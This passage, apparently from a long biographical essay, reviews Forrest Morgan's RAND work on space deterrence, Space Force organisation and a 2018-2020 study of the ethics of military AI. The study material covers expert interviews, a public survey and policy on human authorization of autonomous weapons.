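A full analysis can end in three ways. One side may have a dominant option, meaning one that works at an acceptable risk and cost and that the other side cannot counter. The most effective option may instead be very escalatory or politically damaging, which the team loosely called a saddle point. The team put China's anti-satellite missile in this category, if the United States had no effective defence for its reconnaissance satellites in low orbit. Or the game may end in a draw, with only mediocre options on both sides. The team argued that a draw could be the most stable outcome, because neither side would gain enough from an attack to justify the risks. They thought the superpowers had been in roughly this position for most of the Cold War.

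The method is useful because it makes analysts state their assumptions and consider the enemy's reply before they recommend a new system. The numbers are much less certain than they look. Although engineers can test a receiver against a jammer, nobody can measure how other countries would react to an attack that has never happened. Morgan and colleagues admitted that they had almost no historical data on escalation in space, and that no one can predict how much political damage a government will accept. They also left the final weighing to judgement, because the method has no common scale for comparing a lost satellite with a higher risk of war.

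Morgan's earlier work points to a deeper problem. The method uses one table of escalation scores for both sides, on the assumption that they would rank attacks in much the same way and differ mainly in how much risk they would accept. But two sides can rank the same attack very differently, as NATO and the Serbs did with the Tomahawk missiles in Bosnia, and a single table cannot show where that difference might cause inadvertent escalation. The effectiveness score also covers only one attack, whereas the 2010 study was about an enemy that might disable many satellites at the start of a war.

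Other RAND researchers built a separate model. *Space Competition and the Dynamics of Conflict* (Triezenberg, Langeland and Downing, 2022), which Morgan did not co-write, describes work that began in 2014 on the long-term effects of national investments in space. The researchers combined game theory with artificial intelligence, which *Gaming Space* did not use.

### Advice for a new service

Congress created the US Space Force in December 2019. Three months later, in *A separate space*, Spirtas, Kim and colleagues (2020) advised on how to organise it. Their summary of the research, *Creating a Separate Space Force* (2020), lists the four goals they used to judge what the service should take over: effectiveness, efficiency, independence and a sense of identity.

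According to Breaking Defense (2020), the team wanted the Space Force to absorb most of the Defense Department organisations that operate and buy space systems, including those of the Army and Navy. They also thought it should take over the Missile Defense Agency's satellite operations, but wanted that transfer studied further. They warned that the planned force of 16,000 might be too small, and noted that the Air Force had started with 300,000. The comparison is loose because an air force needs crews and mechanics for thousands of aircraft. Morgan was sixth of the ten authors, so the study is weak evidence of his own views.

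### The 2010 argument after Starlink

Recent work supports much of what Morgan wrote about punishment. A study described in *US Will Have a Tough Time Deterring All Chinese Attacks in Space* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) found that deterring every Chinese attack may be "extremely challenging", partly because of unclear signals and secret technology. The researchers were more hopeful about deterring attacks that create debris or kill people, and thought more resilient satellite systems could reduce the advantage of striking first. CNA (2025), a US research organisation, lists ten factors that affect whether the United States can deter China in space. Its analysts consider attacks that kill people the most escalatory, and think a strike on a launch site may be more escalatory than one in orbit because the site is on sovereign territory. *Gaming Space* had ranked attacks in much the same way.

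Russia may be becoming harder to deter. Tretter (2025), in *Exploring Factors for U.S.-Russia Crisis Stability in Space*, finds that Russian writers' tolerance of risk has stayed fairly constant since 2014, but sees signs that it may be rising in space. She also warns that Russia has learned from the war in Ukraine how to target Western space systems.

In *A Framework of Deterrence in Space Operations*, Flanagan, Martin and colleagues later recommended a mixture of punishment, denial and diplomacy similar to Morgan's, with punishment in several domains. Breaking Defense's *Norms plus counterspace weapons RAND recommends holistic strategy to deter space attack* (2023) quotes RAND's warning that an adversary could mistake some defensive measures for preparations to attack. Anti-satellite weapons in orbit could also give their owner a "use or lose" incentive to fire them in a crisis.

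The premise that has changed most is that militaries rely mainly on a few satellites, and Sayers was right to want more on small ones. SpaceX's Starlink, a network of thousands of small communications satellites, has served Ukraine's forces since 2022 with only limited interruptions, despite Russian jamming and cyber attacks. The arithmetic of *Gaming Space* shows why a missile is a poor weapon against such a network. If a thousand equally busy satellites replaced the four in the worked game, destroying one would remove 0.1 per cent of Blue's communications. The expected loss from a missile would fall from 18.8 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent.

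This protection does not extend to everything in orbit. The United States still has only about ten satellites in its main infrared system for detecting missile launches, so each remains a valuable target. A large network also needs ground stations and software, which an enemy can attack without touching a satellite.

Morgan's assumption that opponents have less to lose in space is also less true now, at least for China, whose forces rely heavily on satellites. This should make Beijing more reluctant to start a war in orbit, although in a fight over Taiwan it would have more ground-based alternatives than the Americans would. In *Deterring Attacks on Space Systems*, Morgan (2024) still sees serious difficulties with both punishment and denial, but he expects new technology and commercial satellites to make a strategy that combines them more robust.

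Large satellite networks may create a new danger from states that depend less on space, because a defence that defeats milder attacks leaves an enemy with only the more extreme ones, as in the worked game. A nuclear explosion in orbit is the only existing form of attack that could plausibly disable a whole network at once, and in 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. The explosion would also damage satellites belonging to Russia, China and neutral countries, which gives China a reason to help prevent it.

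## The military-AI ethics study and the end of the RAND career, 2017 to 2020

In 2017, while still at RAND, Morgan became a lecturer at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. That October he and six colleagues began a year of research on military AI for Project AIR FORCE. Kenneth Bray, the Air Force's director of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance resources, sponsored the work. His field had an early use for AI because drones and other sensors were collecting more images than human analysts could examine. The team had to assess what AI might do for the Air Force over the next 10 to 15 years, what ethical problems it would raise, and whether American ethical concerns would be a handicap against China and Russia.

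The team briefed the Air Force on 27 September 2018 and delivered a draft on 10 October, but approval for public release came only in March 2020. Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues (2020) warn in *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* that much had changed in the meantime. For example, the Defense Department had adopted its own ethical principles for AI in February 2020. One footnote cites a military manual from July 2019, so someone was still revising the text then, but the findings date from 2018.

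Morgan retired from RAND in 2019 and continued teaching. Carnegie Mellon University now lists him as a senior lecturer at its Institute for Strategy & Technology, which studies how new technologies are changing war and peace. The institute's founding director took office in 2023, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Dietrich 2023 Year in Review*, so Morgan probably started in another part of the university. Everyday Martial Artist (2025), a podcast that hosted him as author of *Living the Martial Way*, also listed him as a senior lecturer in July 2025.

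### The seven authors

Benjamin Boudreaux, the second author, is a RAND policy researcher. He has continued to discuss the subject in public, and Worldcrunch quotes him on the American military's interest in using AI "across all warfighting functions". Andrew Lohn is an engineer who had already written about AI and nuclear war. Kelly Klima works on risk and decision-making, and Derek Grossman and Christian Curriden study China and its armed forces. The study has no author biographies, and Mark Ashby's field is unclear.

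The study does not name a project leader or identify who wrote each chapter. The authors' names are not in alphabetical order, so Morgan's place at the head of the list probably means that he led the work. According to a footnote, Robert Latiff, a retired Air Force major general, emailed Morgan in September 2018 about permission to quote him on what commanders need to know before they use autonomous weapons. The quotation is in the final chapter, which suggests that Morgan worked on the findings and recommendations, but the footnote does not indicate who wrote the chapters on ethics, China or Russia.

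### What the experts expected

The team held five informal interviews and 24 structured ones, 17 with AI experts and seven with specialists in China or Russia. In the structured interviews, each person had an hour to answer open questions and then comment on short scenarios. They disagreed about what AI was, and the periods they had in mind ranged from the present to 30 years ahead.

Interviewees cited faster decisions most often among the benefits (13 mentions) and decisions made too fast most often among the risks (seven). When asked about ethics, 11 worried that a machine would make a decision that belonged to a person, and nine worried that people would trust the machine too much.

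The team had doubts about the value of faster decisions. Moving people and weapons often takes much longer than deciding to move them, so a quicker decision may gain little. In a standoff, the United States may even want to give its opponent more time to back down.

### Ethical, operational and strategic risks

One ethical risk is that autonomous weapons could violate the law of armed conflict, which requires armed forces to distinguish combatants from civilians, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions. Critics doubt that software could tell a frightened civilian from an attacker or make the moral judgement that proportionality requires. If an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, its commander, programmer and tester might each have grounds to blame someone else. Some critics also hold that a machine should never decide to kill a person, even when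 it picks a lawful target. The team also identified threats to privacy and human rights, since the same technology helps governments watch their citizens.

Operational risks are the ways a system might fail to do what its commander intends. Operators may misuse a system because they do not understand it, or may trust it too readily. The team cites research on friendly-fire incidents in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which found that operators had reacted quickly and trusted the system without question. An enemy could also corrupt the data from which a system learns, or fool its image recognition. Systems that work well alone may interact badly, as automated trading programs did in the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010.

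Strategic risks affect whether wars start, spread or become nuclear. Under the heading of thresholds, the team considered whether leaders would use force more readily if machines faced the danger instead of their own soldiers. More wars would mean more civilian deaths, even if fewer soldiers died. "Threshold" here refers to the decision to use force at all, unlike the escalation threshold in Morgan's earlier studies. Cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones already let governments attack without risking a pilot, so autonomous weapons would extend an existing temptation.

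The team called the danger in escalation management a "Flash War". For example, two rivals' autonomous aircraft might be patrolling the same stretch of sea when one misreads a manoeuvre and fires. The other side responds automatically, and the exchange grows before anyone in authority knows how it began, leaving diplomats little time to stop it. The team expected machine speed to make both inadvertent and accidental escalation more likely. They also thought the course of such a conflict would be hard to predict, because it would depend on how the two sides' systems interacted, and rivals are unlikely to test their weapons together beforehand.

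The risk to strategic stability concerns nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI could analyse enough data to find all of a country's nuclear launchers, an enemy might be able to destroy them in one attack. The country would then have a reason to use its weapons early in a crisis, before it lost them. Fear that the AI worked could have the same effect even if it did not. Morgan had studied this problem, known as first-strike stability, in relation to space. It also bears on his 2015 study of regional nuclear powers, since better tracking would improve the odds of destroying a small arsenal.

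The team also listed proliferation as a strategic risk. Companies and universities publish much of their AI research, and small drones are cheap, so terrorists and minor powers could acquire weapons that once only rich states could afford.

### What the public would accept

The team also ran an online survey with 26 questions about military AI and nine about the respondents. The team had a legal reason to care about public opinion. Under the Martens Clause, a principle in the law of war since 1899, people remain under the protection of "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties don't cover. Opponents of autonomous weapons argue that the public conscience already forbids these weapons.

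| Is it ethically permissible for the US military to… | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| use a computer program to locate enemy targets? | 87% | 6% |
| keep investing in military AI? | 63% | 16% |
| attack enemy combatants with a swarm of armed autonomous drones? | 45% | 33% |
| use missiles that find and destroy targets without human authorization? | 17% | 70% |
| use autonomous weapons when losing to an enemy who is not using them? | 40% | 36% |
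| use autonomous weapons when losing to an enemy who is using them? | 67% | 13% |

In separate questions, 53 per cent of respondents wanted the United States to work with other countries to ban autonomous weapons, and 22 per cent did not. About 57 per cent thought such weapons were ethically prohibited because nobody could hold them accountable for wrongful actions.

The last two rows of the table are the most useful to compare because their questions differ only in what the enemy is doing. Support rose by 27 percentage points when the enemy was using autonomous weapons. Morgan and colleagues concluded that a war would be prone to escalate if both sides had such weapons. That is a lot to infer from a survey about ethics, since generals and presidents would make the decision, but the result suggests that public disapproval would not restrain those leaders for long. The result is also compatible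 with support for a ban, because someone can want every country to give up a weapon and still want to use it against an enemy who has not.

Other comparisons are less reliable. Far more people accepted autonomous drones than missiles that attack without human authorization, but only the missile question specified that no human would authorize the attack. Some respondents may have imagined that an operator was approving the drones' targets.

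The sample was also smaller than the roughly 2,500 people given in the study's summary. An appendix lists 2,047 responses, of which the team analysed 1,586 after discarding the fastest tenth, the slowest tenth and others that looked careless. The team recruited respondents through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and paid each of them 71 cents. They were not a random sample of Americans. Only 6 per cent were Hispanic, compared with 18 per cent of the population, and 53 per cent had a four-year degree, compared with 30 per cent. Their average age was 36. The team compared this with a national median of 38, but that figure includes children, so the respondents were considerably younger than American adults in general.

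These biases would shift the results in different directions. The sample had too many men, who were more accepting of autonomy than women, and too many Democrats and younger people, who were warier. The opposition to missiles without human authorization still looks solid, because the average answer was disapproving in every party, age group and sex, and among people with military experience. The team also made a smaller claim in the survey chapter, that respondents with military experience felt more strongly that autonomous weapons should be banned, but the appendix does not support it. Their average answer was 3.55 on a five-point scale, against 3.53 for people with no military or government service.

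### Human authorization and its exceptions

The team's position on autonomous weapons depends on what the operator can do. An operator authorizes each attack by a semi-autonomous weapon. A weapon with supervised autonomy attacks by itself, but an operator can stop it. Nobody can intervene when a fully autonomous weapon attacks.

Morgan and colleagues wanted human authorization to be the norm for lethal weapons. They made exceptions for when waiting for an operator would be impractical, such as during a missile attack too large and fast for a crew to handle. The US Navy's Aegis defence system, in service since 1983, has a supervised mode for such attacks, which a sailor can select by pushing a button. They also thought American forces "should be able to match this escalation", within the laws of war, if an enemy began to use fully autonomous weapons. They wanted every such weapon to have an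 override so that its operators could step in promptly.

The override is hard to reconcile with the rest, because by the team's own definition a weapon whose operator can step in is supervised, not fully autonomous. An enemy could also disable the override when it was needed by jamming the radio link. The team recognised that communications might fail, but did not say whether a weapon that loses contact should stop or continue attacking.

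Campaigners want a treaty banning such weapons altogether. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition founded in 2013, counted 26 states in favour of one by 2018. Nearly 4,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed a 2015 open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They had ethical objections, and also feared an arms race that would end with cheap autonomous weapons on the black market. A rule that allows militaries to use full autonomy as a reply does little to prevent this, because they have to develop the weapons in advance to be ready.

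Opponents of a ban answer that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves and that some uses, such as attacking warships on the open ocean, would put few civilians at risk. The United States also argued at the UN that greater autonomy could make attacks more precise. The RAND team did not try to settle the legal argument, but it thought a treaty unlikely, mainly because the leading military powers valued the technology too highly. China had proposed a ban, but defined the weapons so narrowly that its own programmes could probably continue.

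Verification was another obstacle. The difference between a semi-autonomous weapon and a fully autonomous one is often a software setting, which inspectors cannot see from outside. This is as much a problem for the team's own policy as for a treaty. An American commander who intends to match an enemy's full autonomy must first know that the enemy is using it, which the team admitted may be hard to tell in any particular engagement. A commander who wrongly concluded that the enemy was using it would be the one who escalated. A ban might still do some good without inspections, by making the weapons disreputable. The 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons has no inspection system either.

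The Air Force's worry about American scruples had little basis, at least in 2018. The team found no specific ethical or cultural weakness in the United States, China or Russia that an opponent could exploit. In a separate commentary, Boudreaux compared the fear of an AI "ethics gap" to Cold War anxieties about a bomber gap and a space gap.

### Traces of the earlier work

The study's 33-page reference list contains nothing by Forrest Morgan, though it includes work by his co-authors, such as Lohn's paper on AI and nuclear war and an article by Grossman on the Chinese military. The passage on escalation management has no footnotes. It uses the terms "inadvertent" and "accidental", as *Dangerous Thresholds* had, but strategists were using both long before Morgan, so the vocabulary alone is weak evidence of his influence.

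One of the interview scenarios is closer to Morgan's work. The United States is fighting a limited war over disputed islands, and enemy air defences are shooting down its aircraft. Its leaders let an AI system fire missiles at the enemy's radars without human approval, and American forces begin to win. The system then predicts that the enemy will attack every American airbase and carrier group in the region, and recommends a large preemptive attack on airbases and missile command centres in the enemy's homeland. The interviewer asks what the risks are.

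Morgan had raised much the same problem six years earlier in his Estonian case, where air defences also gave one side a military reason to strike the other's homeland. The new element is a machine that recommends the strike. A commander may find it hard to question the machine's prediction, especially if it has just been right about the radars.

In the survey chapter, the team also uses "escalation threshold" in Morgan's sense when it describes one side's first use of autonomous weapons as a step that makes the other side feel justified in using them too. Elsewhere, the team warns against software that might recommend actions without regard to such thresholds. It suggests that China and Russia may worry about this more than other countries because of their "political and strategic cultures", an idea that also appears in Morgan's book on Japan.

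The experts interviewed also included Kevin Pollpeter, a co-author of *Dangerous Thresholds*, and Michael Chase and Edward Geist, who had worked with Morgan on other RAND studies. None of this establishes who wrote any particular passage, and several people at RAND could have written about escalation in these terms. But the island scenario is so close to Morgan's earlier work that he probably contributed to it.

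AI is less central to *Military Trends and the Future of Warfare*, another 2020 RAND study, which Morgan wrote with Raphael Cohen. They treat it as one of six trends that could shape war over the following decade or so. The others include the shrinking size of American conventional forces and the modernisation of China's and Russia's. This is consistent with the AI study, whose authors thought AI was more likely to spread steadily through existing forces than to cause a sudden transformation.

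### The forecasts in late 2026

The team left out superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, because it did not expect any within 10 to 15 years. Counted from 2018, that period ends between 2028 and 2033, so the forecast has not failed, but it is now much less secure. AI has advanced faster than the steady pace the team thought most likely, and prominent researchers now take seriously the possibility of superintelligence before the period ends. The forecast about a treaty has held up better, since no treaty banning autonomous weapons is in force. *What Role Should AI Play in War?* (Silk, 2024) reports that officials from over 60 nations agreed on a blueprint for military AI in September 2024, though China stayed out. The blueprint is not legally binding, and the RAND team had expected such commitments to be easier to reach than a treaty. Morgan appears to have published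 nothing more on AI since 2020.
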